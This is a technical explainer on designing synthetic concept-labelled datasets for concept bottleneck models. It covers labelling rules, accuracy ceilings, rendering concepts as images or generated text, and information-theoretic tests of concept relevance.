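Skirzyński and colleagues label their robots, which come in two types called Glorps and Drents, with a weighted score and an element of chance. Under the main rule, which they call balanced, the score s starts at −16.5 and changes as follows:

- add 6 for each of a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears
- add 8 for pointy feet
- subtract 3 for knees
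- subtract 2 for elbows

The logistic function converts the score to a probability:

P(Glorp) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4.2s))

A positive score favours Glorp and a negative one favours Drent. The points for all eight parts add up to 33, and the constant subtracts half of that. Reversing all eight parts changes the sign of the score but not its size, so exactly half of the robots have a positive score.

The points are whole numbers and the constant ends in .5, so no score can be closer to zero than 0.5. Only two patterns of parts come that close:

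| | Pattern at +0.5 | Pattern at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −16.5 | −16.5 |
| Six-point parts | two of the five: +12 | three of the five: +18 |
| Feet | pointy: +8 | flat: 0 |
| Knees | present: −3 | absent: 0 |
| Elbows | absent: 0 | present: −2 |
| Score | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Probability of Glorp | 89% | 11% |

There are ten ways to choose two parts out of five and ten ways to choose three, so the two patterns cover 20 of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations of the eight parts, or 7.8% of robots. For a score of 0.5, the exponent is −4.2 × 0.5 = −2.1, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.122) = 0.891. All other robots score at least 1.5 in either direction and receive the favoured label with a probability of at least 99.8%.

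A model that knows every part can do no better than give each robot its favoured label. It is right for 89.1% of the 7.8% of robots near zero and for 99.97% of the rest, on average:

0.078 × 0.891 + 0.922 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.991

The ceiling is therefore about 99%. The factor of 4.2 controls the amount of randomness. With a factor of 1, the same scores would give a ceiling of 93.5%.

No single part decides the label under this rule. Changing the feet alone would change the favoured label for 47% of robots, changing one of the six-point parts would do so for 28%, and changing the knees or elbows would do so for 16%. Getting one concept wrong therefore often leaves the favoured label unchanged, whereas on a valid Sudoku board it would change the label.

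Skirzyński and colleagues also use a sparse rule with only three relevant parts. The score starts at 2, gains 5 for a closed mouth and 8 for pointy feet, and loses 5 for knees. It is negative only for robots with an open mouth, flat feet and knees, which score −3. One robot in eight has this combination, so 87.5% of robots are Glorps. All scores are at least 2 away from zero, which makes the labels practically deterministic. The weighted rule is equivalent to a single logical clause: a robot is a Glorp if it has a closed mouth OR pointy feet OR no knees.

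The sparse rule is useful for studying a rare class, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on that class. A model that called every robot a Glorp would be right 87.5% of the time without using the images. On this data, the builder should report how many Drents a model finds as well as its overall accuracy.

### Checking the rule itself

The MNLogic generator ensures that no clause is a tautology (always true) or a contradiction (always false). This check is useful, but faults can also arise from how clauses combine. The formula (c1 OR c2) AND (c1 OR NOT c2) passes the check, yet it is true exactly when c1 is true, so the second digit never affects the label. Adding the clauses (NOT c1 OR c2) and (NOT c1 OR NOT c2) makes the formula a contradiction, so every example would have the label 0 even though each clause passes the check.

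The builder should therefore check the complete formula. Each label must occur for at least one combination of concepts, and each concept meant to matter must change the label in at least one combination when it alone is changed. With a dozen concepts, a program can try every combination. With a hundred, it can run the same checks using a satisfiability solver, which searches for a combination that makes a formula true. The checks must cover only combinations that the sampler can produce. For instance, the tile rule fails them if every bordered tile is striped.

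A knowledge base with several rules needs a further check for overlaps and gaps. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, present FLUENT, a method that explains an image by choosing the expert rule that fits it best. To score its choices, they need images that satisfy exactly one rule. Their synthetic data have 16 concepts with invented names, three classes and two rules per class. An image belongs to the class Kallow if it satisfies either of these:

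- (Alorn OR Vornex) AND (Krad OR Zandool), with no Guffit, Smeek, Hebda or Wexil
- (Alorn OR Vornex) AND (Frib OR Voop), with no Krad, Zandool, Heffix or Sorbax

No image can satisfy both rules, because one requires Krad or Zandool and the other forbids them. Mirhaji and colleagues confirmed by enumeration that no two of the six rules can hold at once. Each rule mentions eight concepts. The concepts Floom, Opple, Yintar and Zorf appear in the images but in none of the rules, so they are distractors.

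However, the rules leave many concept vectors without a label. If all six have the same structure as the Kallow rules, each is true for 9 of the 256 combinations of its eight concepts. Together they cover 54/256, or 21%, of all possible concept vectors. The generator has to avoid the other 79%, which makes the concepts depend on one another.

Counting how many examples each rule produces is also useful. One rule for the class Vumble accounted for 33 of that class's 100 test images when the training set had 500 images per class, and for 62 when it had 5,000. Mirhaji and colleagues point out that comparing training sizes therefore mixes two changes, one in the amount of training data and one in the share of each rule. Fixing those shares in advance would have prevented this.

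OpenHypBench rejects any causal specification in which the causes form a cycle, because if A depends on B and B depends on A, the program can't compute either one first. It also rejects specifications that refer to undefined parents, lack a variable on which an effect should depend, or apply arithmetic to categories. It runs these checks before generating any data, which is especially important because a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the candidate mechanisms.

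### Deterministic and noisy labels

When the rule is deterministic, every wrong answer on a correctly labelled test set is due to the model. Deterministic rules also let researchers count reasoning shortcuts exactly.

A probabilistic rule lets the builder test whether a model's confidence is justified. A robot with a score of +0.5 has an 89% chance of being a Glorp, so a model that gives a probability of 99% is overconfident, whichever label the robot received. Real datasets usually have only one label per example, so the builder can't use them to check confidence on an individual case. The drawback of a probabilistic rule is that 11% of the robots with this score are labelled Drent, and a model that predicts Glorp for them is marked wrong even though it chose the more probable label. The builder can separate chance from error by storing the more probable label next to the one the program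 drew.

Builders who want to imitate careless annotators can flip labels at random instead. Yang and colleagues flip none, 10% or 20% of the training labels and leave the test labels clean. Skirzyński and colleagues do the same with up to 30% of the training labels for Sudoku boards. Flipping fewer than half of the labels leaves the correct label in the majority for every concept vector, so a model with enough data can still learn the rule. If the builder also flipped 20% of the test labels, no model could be expected to score above 80%.

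Random flips are equally likely for easy and difficult cases, but noise under the balanced rule falls mostly on difficult ones. Only 0.9% of robots receive the label that their score makes less likely, and nearly all of them come from the two patterns next to zero. This is closer to the disagreement one would expect among experts, who seldom argue over clear cases.

### The best attainable accuracy

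Before training any model, the builder can use the rule and the concept distribution to calculate the best attainable accuracy. Useful comparisons are the accuracy from always predicting the most common label and the best accuracy attainable from the listed concepts alone.

| Rule | Most common label | Every feature known | Listed concepts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| MNMath, two equations | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
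| Sudoku, half of boards valid | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Robots, balanced rule | 50% | 99.1% | 93.0% |
| Robots, sparse rule | 87.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The balanced rule has a lower figure for the listed concepts because elbows affect the label but are not on the list. For 20 of the 128 combinations of the seven listed concepts, the favoured label depends on whether the robot has elbows. For example, a robot with pointy feet, knees and two six-point parts scores +0.5 without elbows and −1.5 with them. The best guess for such combinations is right 55% of the time, which lowers the overall ceiling to 93%. A linear label predictor can reach this ceiling by subtracting the average elbow penalty, one point, from every score.

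After correcting all seven concepts, Skirzyński and colleagues measured 92.0% accuracy for a standard CBM. This is close to 93%, so the label predictor had almost nothing left to learn, although it would look poor if compared with 99%. The gap between 93% and 99% also matters when comparing a CBM with an ordinary neural network, which can in principle use the elbows in the image. At 32 × 32 pixels, however, the elbows are hard to detect, so the network's advantage may be small in practice.

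The same calculation explains a larger failure on test robots whose foot subtype is missing from training and therefore from the annotators' concept list. Without information about the feet and elbows, the best attainable accuracy on these robots is 77%. The CBM reached that accuracy once every listed concept was correct, so a better training method could not have helped.

Accuracy above the ceiling is also a warning sign. If a CBM scored 96% on the balanced rule with the seven concepts, it would have to be getting information from another source, such as a label leak or concept predictions that also encode the elbows. On 10,000 test images, chance alone would rarely move the result by more than half a percentage point.

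The form of the label predictor can lower the maximum accuracy further. The formula (c1 OR c2) AND (NOT c1 OR NOT c2) is true when exactly one of the two concepts is true. A predictor that compares a weighted sum of the concepts with a threshold can get at most three of the four combinations right. If all four are equally common, a CBM with a linear label predictor can't exceed 75% accuracy on this rule, even with perfect concepts.

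## Rendering concepts as images, text or vectors

A model receives only the rendered input, so it can detect a concept only if the rendering preserves it. The main requirement for a renderer is therefore invertibility, meaning that the value of every concept c can be recovered from the input x, or H(c | x) = 0. The builder may hide a concept on purpose, for example to test how a model performs with missing information, but hiding one by accident makes the model look worse than it is.

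Suppose the tile program draws its stripes so finely that they blur into an even shade. Striped and plain tiles then look the same, so a full bit of uncertainty about the stripes remains, and no model can detect them better than by guessing. The best attainable label accuracy falls from 100% to 87.5%, because the label of a triangle without a border depends on the stripes, which the picture no longer shows. A researcher unaware of the blurring would probably conclude that the model's concept detector is weak.

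### Rows of numbers

The simplest renderer passes the concept values on unchanged. Skirzyński and colleagues offer their robots as a table with the true value of every concept. Passing on the true values removes all errors in concept detection, so any remaining error comes from the rule's randomness, the concept list or the label predictor.

Most vector renderers mix the concepts, and the mixture determines what a model can recover. If the tile program output the single number c1 + c2 + c3, a model could recover how many of the three concepts were present but not which ones. It could recover both from 4c1 + 2c2 + c3, which gives each of the eight concept vectors its own value from 0 to 7.

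Noise can still make some concepts much harder to read than others. If the program adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a reader who rounds to the nearest value from 0 to 7 gets the triangle wrong 4% of the time, the stripes 12% and the border 28%. The average error of 15% doesn't show this difference.

Concepts are easier to recover when they are spread over more numbers than there are concepts. Sui and colleagues spread 12 concepts over 32 numbers in their synthetic account-access data, and SynthSAEBench also mixes concepts into synthetic activation vectors.

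### Drawn robots

A drawing program gives the builder close control over a picture because it places every part by explicit instructions. Skirzyński and colleagues draw their robots in two tones, with 71 possible colour schemes. Their experiments use pictures of only 32 × 32 pixels, so small parts lose detail. They report that at low resolution a machine can still tell an open mouth from a closed one, although people can't, and that neither can make out knees. The concept detectors they trained did no better than chance on knees.

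Low resolution may not be the only cause. Skirzyński and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a language model that accepts images, identify the concepts in 224-pixel pictures, which have 49 times as many pixels. It was also right about knees for only 50% of robots. Either the knees are hard to see even at that size, or this model is bad at finding them.

The 7,680 robots and 71 colour schemes give 545,280 possible pictures, so a program could render them all at 32 × 32 pixels and search for identical pictures that come from different concept vectors. If a robot looks exactly the same with and without knees, no model can tell the two apart. If no such duplicates exist, the pixels contain the information and the trained detectors failed to use it.

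A concept that the model cannot read from its input can also be useful. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest using low-resolution pictures to imitate a setting where the model sees only small images but an expert has the sharp originals. The expert can then supply values that the model could not detect, and interventions should help most in these cases.

### Composed digits

A builder can also assemble pictures from real images with known labels. For MNMath and MNLogic, Bortolotti and colleagues take handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images, and place k of them side by side to make one picture of 28k × 28 pixels. The order is fixed, so the third concept is always the third digit from the left. Real handwriting varies in ways that are hard to imitate with a drawing program, and MNIST already includes the digit labels. However, some of its digits are ambiguous,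 such as 4s that look like 9s.

Rare misreadings add up when a picture contains many digits, and the Sudoku boards of Skirzyński and colleagues each contain 81. The program that draws them prints about a third of the digits in black type as the puzzle's starting values and fills in the rest in blue, using handwriting-like fonts that differ from board to board. It also adds small candidate digits to 22% of the cells, like a solver's pencil marks. The builder can make the boards harder to read by using fewer pixels per cell, without changing the digits or the labelling rule.

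| Pixels per cell | Digits read correctly | Concepts detected correctly | Boards with a wrong concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 92.3% | 58.7% |

At 10 pixels per cell, the model still reads almost 99% of the digits correctly, but more than half of the boards have at least one wrong concept. Independent errors would produce about this rate. If the model misreads each of the 81 digits independently with probability 1.1%, it makes at least one mistake on 1 − 0.989⁸¹ = 59% of boards.

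Concept errors are not independent, because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once. If they were independent, a concept accuracy of 92.3% would put at least one wrong concept on 89% of boards. A builder who estimates the harm from average concept accuracy alone can therefore be far off. The number of pixels may also not explain every misreading, since the handwriting on the test boards never appears in training.

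### Three-dimensional scenes

A program builds a 3D scene by placing objects, lights and a camera, and software such as Blender computes the picture. Bortolotti and colleagues' CLE4EVR images measure 240 × 320 pixels and contain a varying number of objects. Each object has one of three sizes, ten shapes, ten colours and two materials, and its position and rotation can vary continuously.

Such scenes look more natural than drawings, but objects can hide one another (occlusion). Suppose a scene contains two red cubes and a blue sphere, and the sphere completely hides one cube. The program labels the scene positive because the cubes match in colour and shape, but the picture shows only one cube and the sphere, so nobody could find the matching pair.

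Complete occlusion can hide a match but can't create one, so it causes errors only in positive scenes. If half of the scenes were positive and occlusion hid the only match in 4% of those, a model that identified every visible object correctly would still mislabel 2% of all scenes.

The builder can prevent this, because rendering software can record which object each pixel belongs to. The program counts the visible pixels of every object and rearranges or discards the scene if any count is too low. Crowded scenes fail this test more often, so discarding the scenes that fail changes p(c).

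Viewpoint causes further ambiguities. A cylinder seen from one end can look like a sphere, and a small object close to the camera can take up as much of the picture as a large one further back. Shadows and the floor help separate size from distance, but only if the picture includes them.

Object numbering can also be arbitrary. If the latent vector lists a red cube as object 1 and a blue sphere as object 2, swapping the numbers leaves the picture unchanged, so a model can recover the values only as an unordered set. The builder should either score predictions without regard to order or define the order by position, as with the cars of a train.

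### Generated photographs

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,400 realistic generated pictures for testing models trained on photographs of birds, since pictures of robots and cubes are of little use for this. Each shows a species from the CUB dataset with one feature that the species doesn't normally have.

They used FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model that turns text prompts into images. The model starts from random noise. At each of many steps, it predicts the noise in the current image, given the prompt, and subtracts some of it. The builder can no longer set a concept directly, only request it in the prompt.

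Image prompts often fail when they contradict what the model has learned. When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, FLUX produced an ordinary one with a blue crown. Bader and colleagues observe that diffusion models generally follow prompts well but are less reliable with new combinations of features. Blue jays in photographs have blue crowns, and FLUX presumably followed this association instead of the prompt.

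Their remedy, Tied Diffusion Guidance, generates two images at once:

1. Write one prompt for a blue jay with a yellow crown and another for simply a bird with a yellow crown. The second is easy, because many real birds fit it.
2. Start both images from the same random noise.
3. At each step, let the model predict the noise in each image separately.
4. Compare the two predictions at every position. Where they differ least, replace both with their average. Elsewhere, keep them as they are.
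5. Subtract the noise, and average over a smaller share of positions at the next step.
6. Keep the blue jay and discard the other bird.

If the two predictions at some position are 0.40 and 0.44, for example, averaging turns both into 0.42. The share of positions to average, η, depends on the time t, which runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image):

η = ((t − t_min) / (t_max − t_min))¹⁰

This formula applies between t_max and t_min. Above t_max, η is 1, so the two images are identical. Below t_min, η is 0, so they develop independently. For colours and shapes, Bader and colleagues set t_max to 0.9 and t_min to 0.2. The share then drops quickly, to 21% at t = 0.8 and 3% at t = 0.7. Patterns are harder to change, so they set t_max to 0.6 for patterns, which keeps the images fully tied for longer.

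The method probably works because the early steps set the image's broad layout. The blue jay starts as an image where a yellow crown is natural, and the later steps add the details of a jay. Patterns and beak shapes need a more specific second bird, such as a song sparrow for a striped breast or a hummingbird for a needle-shaped bill.

Tied Diffusion Guidance doesn't always succeed, so Bader and colleagues filtered the results heavily:

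1. **Species.** They generated 20 pictures of each of the 200 CUB species without any changes and kept the 33 species that a bird classifier recognised every time.
2. **Features.** They tested InternVL-2.5-8B, a model that answers questions about images, on real CUB photographs and kept the 45 features that it identified with at least 90% accuracy.
3. **Pictures.** They generated 500 pictures for each of the 33 × 45 = 1,485 combinations. InternVL checked whether the new feature was present, and they kept the 50 correct pictures about which it was most confident. Combinations with fewer than 50 correct pictures dropped out, which left 831.
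4. **Human check.** Volunteers looked at 40 random pictures per feature. Bader and colleagues removed features that were clearly present in fewer than 90% of them, as well as individual combinations that looked wrong. This left 768 combinations with 50 pictures each.

The finished dataset has 32 concepts, which the appendix lists by name. The list does not include the yellow crown, the paper's opening example. The paper's abstract gives the number of concepts as 45, but that is the number of candidates from the second step.

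In a separate test, volunteers chose the feature they saw from a list of alternatives, such as all the crown colours. They picked the intended feature 94.0% of the time and avoided the feature it had replaced 96.8% of the time. These figures are a sensible standard for judging models on the same pictures.

The bird's other features are less certain. For six of the 33 species, volunteers recognised the intended species in no more than half of the pictures. Bader and colleagues accept this because their test only requires the feature to appear in unfamiliar combinations. But each picture therefore has verified values only for the new feature and the one it replaced, not for a full concept vector. A researcher who assumed that all other blue jay features were present would be relying on unchecked labels. The filter may also favour some models over others, since it used InternVL and kept the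 pictures that were easiest for that model.

### Text written by a language model

A language model can turn a list of concept values into fluent text, but it can also omit a value, state it vaguely or add something not on the list. The builder has to check that the text conveys the intended concepts and no others.

Skirzyński and colleagues provide three sets of captions for their robots. Two use fixed patterns, such as "Head is round" or "Head = round", from which a short program could recover every value. GPT-4o-mini wrote the third set from the robots' attributes, describing each robot in one to three sentences of everyday language. Skirzyński and colleagues stored these captions so that every experiment uses the same ones.

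The concepts are harder to recover from the freer captions. One caption calls a round body "barrel-shaped", which most readers would understand, but it also calls pointy trapezoid feet "tapered". Some robots have flat trapezoid feet, so the reader has to decide whether "tapered" means pointy, and the feet are the most heavily weighted part in the labelling rule. Skirzyński and colleagues publish their prompts and sample captions but give no error rate for the captions.

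They also created captions that hide a concept on purpose. A masked attribute appears only in general terms, as in "it has feet", while an omitted attribute doesn't appear at all. Omission is ambiguous for a part that may be absent, because a reader might reasonably conclude from a caption that doesn't mention antennae that the robot has none. To hide the value completely, the builder must leave antennae out of the captions for robots with and without them, and the model must learn that the omission doesn't indicate whether a robot has antennae.

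The robots generator can also withhold a concept's annotation without hiding the concept in the input. In one setting, the program removes a concept's training label with probability 1.5p if the concept is present and 0.5p if it is absent. If p is 20% and the concept is present in half of the robots, it will be present in only 44% of those whose label remains. The input still shows whether the concept is present, so an error at test time reflects what the model learned rather than missing information in the input.

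Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, make the language model part of a structural causal model. Their three datasets consist of interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts describing symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. The texts average between 311 and 351 words. The program produces each one as follows:

1. Compute the concepts from the causal model and store the random numbers used.
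2. Draw a persona, which contains details such as the writer's job and hobbies, and a template, which outlines the structure of the text.
3. Give GPT-4o the concept values, the persona and the template, and let it write the text at temperature zero, which means always choosing the most probable next piece of text.

Generating text at temperature zero removes the randomness from the writing, so the text depends only on values the program has stored. Without other sources of variation, each combination of concepts would produce only one text, and the texts would be repetitive. The personas and templates restore some variety. For the job applications, Toker and colleagues made 990 personas and derived 1,235 templates from 342 real personal statements.

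With everything stored, the program can generate the text that would have resulted if one concept had been different. It keeps the random numbers, persona and template, sets the chosen concept to its new value, recomputes all concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. In the job data, gender affects education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender may change these too. The difference between a model's predictions for the two texts measures the total effect of gender, including its effect through education. To measure only the direct effect, a builder would have to hold the other concepts fixed.

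Even with the noise fixed and the temperature at zero, changing a single word in a prompt can lead GPT-4o to write different sentences elsewhere in the text. The shared persona and template limit these changes, but any that remain become part of the measured effect. Models that run on a company's servers can also give slightly different answers to identical prompts, so the builder should publish the finished texts along with the program.

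In Toker and colleagues' evaluation, human annotators confirmed that GPT-4o had conveyed the concept values correctly in the texts. The nurse interviews have an additional safeguard, because every template includes a question about each concept. The personas are a possible weak point. In the nurse data, each persona consists of three informal remarks related to a concept but not meant to reveal its value. If a remark hinted at the nurse's age, for instance, it could contradict the age the program had sampled.

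Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, use generated text to test methods for detecting and steering concepts inside a language model. They start from short descriptions of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and create 144 training texts for each:

- For the 72 positive texts, GPT-4o-mini answers ordinary instructions and works the concept into its answers.
- For the 72 negative texts, the language model under study answers instructions without any mention of the concept. All concepts share the same negative texts, which saves money.

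The test data also include hard negatives. GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, picks those with several meanings and writes texts that use them in an unrelated sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative could be a text about a bank that lends money. A detector that only looks for words such as "bank" would wrongly flag it.

These labels record what the builder requested, which may differ from what the text contains. A positive text might mention the concept only in passing, or a negative text might express it by chance. The second error is more likely for broad concepts. If 5% of ordinary answers contain polite phrases, about 5% of the negative labels for "polite phrases" are wrong. Positive and negative texts also come from different models, so their style may reveal the label, a problem that belongs with the checks on distractors.

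Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example, so the 36,000 positive training texts for a set of 500 concepts cost about $2. At 30 seconds per text, a person would need 300 hours to check them all, which would defeat the purpose of generating them. The practical solution is to check a random sample of each concept's texts.

### Testing whether the concepts are readable

The same procedure works for pictures, texts and vectors:

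1. Render new inputs in which every value of a concept occurs equally often. Otherwise a reader who always reports the common value will look accurate.
2. Train a probe for each concept. A probe is a separate model whose only task is to recover that concept, and it should get plenty of training examples with correct values.
3. Ask people to read the same inputs at the size the model receives, with "can't tell" as one of the possible answers.
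4. Report the error for each concept separately, next to the error expected from guessing.
5. Change one concept while keeping everything else fixed, including the style. If readings of unrelated concepts change as well, the renderer is altering more than it should.

Comparing probes with people helps to locate the problem:

| Probe | People | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeed | the rendering preserves the concept |
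| succeeds | fail | the detail is too fine for people, like the robots' mouths at low resolution |
| fails | succeed | the probe needs more data or a better architecture |
| fails | fail | the rendering probably hides the concept, like the robots' knees at 32 × 32 pixels |

A successful probe proves that the information is present, but a probe can also fail when the information is there. After a failed probe, the builder can render the same examples at a larger size, and if the error drops sharply, resolution was the problem.

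The sample also has to be large enough. With 40 pictures per feature and a pass mark of 90%, as in SUB, a feature that is clearly visible in only 85% of its pictures still has about a one in four chance of passing. Using 400 pictures would reduce that chance to well under 1%.

With an error rate for each concept, the builder can work out how a CBM ought to perform. Take the robots' balanced rule, and suppose that a model detects every listed concept perfectly except the knees, about which it guesses. The guess decides the predicted label for robots with pointy feet and two of the five six-point parts, and for robots with flat feet and three of them. These make up 31.25% of all robots, and the model is right about half of them. It is almost always right about the others:

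0.6875 × 1 + 0.3125 × 0.5 ≈ 0.844

Skirzyński and colleagues measured 84.5% for a standard CBM before any interventions, compared with the 93% attainable when every listed concept is known. The knees alone can therefore account for nearly all of the gap.

The drawing causes only part of the loss. A model that ignored the knees could call the first group Glorps and the second group Drents. It would be right 72% of the time in those groups and 91.3% of the time overall, so the unreadable knees make only 1.7 points of the loss unavoidable. The other 6.9 points arise because the CBM's label predictor was trained on true concept values and gives full weight to the knee concept, even though the detector's output for it is only a guess.

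## Checking that each concept carries information about the label

A concept can appear in the labelling rule and show up clearly in the input but still be useless because it never affects the label in the sampled data. For example, the tile's border is useless when every bordered tile is striped. A builder can look for useless concepts with three measures, each of which misses some cases.

### Three measures of relevance

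- The mutual information I(cᵢ; Y) is what concept cᵢ reveals about the label to someone who knows nothing else about the example.
- The conditional mutual information I(cᵢ; Y | all other concepts) is what cᵢ adds for someone who already knows every other concept.
- The accuracy lost is the drop in accuracy when an ideal predictor, which always picks the more probable label, no longer sees cᵢ.

The tile's label has an entropy of 0.954 bits. The label is positive for half of striped tiles, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and for a quarter of plain tiles, which leaves 0.811 bits. The average is 0.906 bits, so knowing only whether a tile is striped gives 0.049 bits of information about its label.

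The stripes carry more information about the label once the shape and border are known. They then matter only for triangles without a border, which make up a quarter of all tiles. On those tiles, the stripes determine which of two equally likely labels is correct, which is one bit, so they provide 0.25 bits on average. Without the stripes, an ideal predictor has to guess on those tiles and gets half of them wrong, so its accuracy falls by 12.5 percentage points.

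| | Alone | Given the other concepts | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle (c1) | 0.549 bits | 0.75 bits | 37.5 points |
| Striped (c2) | 0.049 bits | 0.25 bits | 12.5 points |
| Bordered (c3) | 0.049 bits | 0.25 bits | 12.5 points |
| Colour | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 points |

These figures are not shares of the label's entropy, because they don't add up to it. Across the three concepts, the first column sums to 0.646 bits and the second to 1.25. The total is right only when the concepts are added one at a time, each measured given the ones before it. The triangle provides 0.549 bits, the stripes add 0.156 once the shape is known, and the border adds 0.25 once both are known. Adding them in another order splits the same total differently.

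A concept can have mutual information with the label even if the labeling rule doesn't use it. Suppose the program also prints a star on 90% of triangles and 10% of squares. The star isn't part of the rule, but it alone gives 0.31 bits about the label, six times as much as the stripes, because it is correlated with the shape. Its conditional information about the label, given the other concepts, is zero.

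The conditional measure has the opposite weakness and can reject concepts that matter. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes between concepts that are informative about a task, concepts that are redundant (such as "dark colour" once "black" is known), and concepts that are necessary. When two concepts always agree, neither adds information about the label once the other is known, so both score zero even if the label depends on them.

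The Sudoku benchmark is an extreme case because each of its 27 concepts has zero conditional information given the other 26. If all nine rows of a filled board are correct, each digit appears nine times. If eight blocks are also correct, they contain eight copies of each digit, so the ninth block must be correct too. The same reasoning works for any row or column. An ideal predictor could therefore do without any one concept. It could even do without six at once, one row from each band of three blocks and one column from each stack of three, because if the blocks and the other two rows or columns are correct, the third must be too. But it can't do without all 27, so a builder who removes concepts with zero conditional information should remove one at a time and recalculate after each.

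Measuring accuracy can't detect a concept that changes how likely a label is without changing which label is more likely. Suppose a label is positive 90% of the time when a concept is present and 60% of the time when it is absent. The best guess is always "positive", so an ideal predictor loses no accuracy without the concept, even though the concept gives 0.09 bits of information about the label when it is present half the time. Without the concept, however, a model can't tell whether the probability of a positive label is 90% or 60%. A concept can be informative without affecting accuracy only when labels are noisy. If a deterministic rule sets the labels, removing a concept lowers the ideal predictor's accuracy exactly when the concept's conditional information is above zero.

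### Concepts that matter only together

Exclusive-or is the rule that makes a label positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. With two fair coins, the four combinations are equally likely:

| c1 | c2 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever the value of c1, the label is positive half the time, so c1 alone gives 0 bits of information about the label. The same is true of c2. Together they determine the label and give 1 bit. Screening concepts one at a time and dropping those with no information would therefore discard both c1 and c2, while keeping any concept that doesn't affect the label but happens to correlate with it.

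For each concept, the conditional measure is 1 bit and the accuracy loss is 50 points. Testing pairs of concepts would also work here, but it would fail for a label that is positive when an odd number of three concepts is present, because any two of those concepts together carry no information about the label.

When the label is the XOR of two independent concepts, c1 and c2, and each is present half the time, neither concept alone carries any information about the label. If c1 is instead present 60% of the time, c2 alone gives 0.03 bits, because the label agrees with "c2 is absent" 60% of the time. c1 alone still gives nothing, because c2 is still present half the time. A screen that tests concepts one at a time could then keep c2 and discard c1, even though the label depends on both.

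Weaker versions of the problem are common. Under the robots' balanced rule, the knees alone give about 0.02 bits of information about the label, but they give 0.16 bits when the other seven parts are known. This is because the knees' three points can change the label only when the other parts' total score is close to zero.

### Exact calculation and estimates from a sample

All the figures so far come from listing every combination with its probability, so they have no sampling error. When there are too many combinations to list, the builder has to estimate the figures from generated examples.

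An estimate is useful even when an exact calculation is possible, because the calculation tests the design and the estimate tests the file that the program wrote. If the exact value for the stripes is 0.25 bits and the estimate from a large file is 0.10 bits, the sampler or the labelling code probably has a bug.

The simplest estimate, called the plug-in estimate, replaces each probability in the formula with its frequency in the sample. It tends to be too high. Red and blue tiles will rarely have exactly the same share of positive labels in a sample, even though colour is irrelevant, and mutual information can't be negative, so chance differences in either direction count as information. For a concept that is independent of the label, the average error is roughly

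(number of concept values − 1) × (number of labels − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where N is the number of examples. With 100 tiles, colour appears to give 0.007 bits on average. An irrelevant concept with ten values, like the robots' foot subtype, would appear to give 0.065 bits, more than the stripes really do.

The error is larger for conditional estimates, because they split the sample into a group for each combination of the other concepts. With twelve yes-or-no concepts, the other eleven form 2,048 groups. A sample of 10,000 would put about five examples in each group, and even if the labels were coin tosses, an irrelevant concept would seem to add roughly 0.15 bits. With 100 concepts, almost every combination is unique, so a plug-in estimate implies that the concepts determine the label completely, even if the labels are shuffled.

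Shuffling is in fact the usual remedy. A permutation test compares the estimate with what chance alone produces:

1. Estimate the mutual information between the concept and the label.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples. This breaks any link to the concept but keeps the number of positive labels.
3. Estimate the mutual information again, and repeat the shuffle 1,000 times.
4. Count the shuffles that give at least as much information as the original data. Add one to the count, and divide by 1,001 to obtain the p-value.

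For 100 tiles, about 95% of shuffles give less than 0.028 bits. The stripes would exceed this threshold in about seven out of ten samples, and with 500 tiles they would almost always pass the test. If the test is inconclusive, the builder can generate more examples and repeat it.

To test conditional information, the builder shuffles labels only among examples that agree on all the other concepts. This requires several examples per combination, and with 100 concepts hardly any examples share one. If the builder tests 100 irrelevant concepts at a threshold of 5%, about five will pass by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of concepts prevents most of these errors, but it lowers the threshold to 0.0005, and reaching a p-value that small takes at least 1,999 shuffles. A small p-value also doesn't mean a concept is important, because in a large enough dataset even a thousandth of a bit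 of information is statistically significant. The builder should therefore publish the amount of information in bits along with the p-value.

### Information that a model can use

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

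Their alternative, usable information, depends on a predictive family V, the set of models that the reader may use. Each model f in V outputs a probability for every label, either from an input x or from no input at all (∅). The definition has two steps:

- H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any model in V can achieve, and H_V(Y) is the same without an input.
- I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

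The family must also allow a model to ignore its input, so that extra information never makes the best prediction worse. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For smaller families, usable information can be asymmetric, unlike mutual information, so X may help to predict Y more than Y helps to predict X. Processing X can also increase usable information, as decrypting a message does, but it can't increase mutual information.

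Exclusive-or shows how much the model family matters. The two concepts contain 1 bit of information about the label, but logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the concepts into a probability, can use none of it and can do no better than predict 50% every time. If the builder adds a third input that is 1 only when both concepts are present, logistic regression can use the whole bit. The tile rule requires no added input, because 2c1 + c2 + c3 is at least 3 for every positive tile and at most 2 for every negative one.

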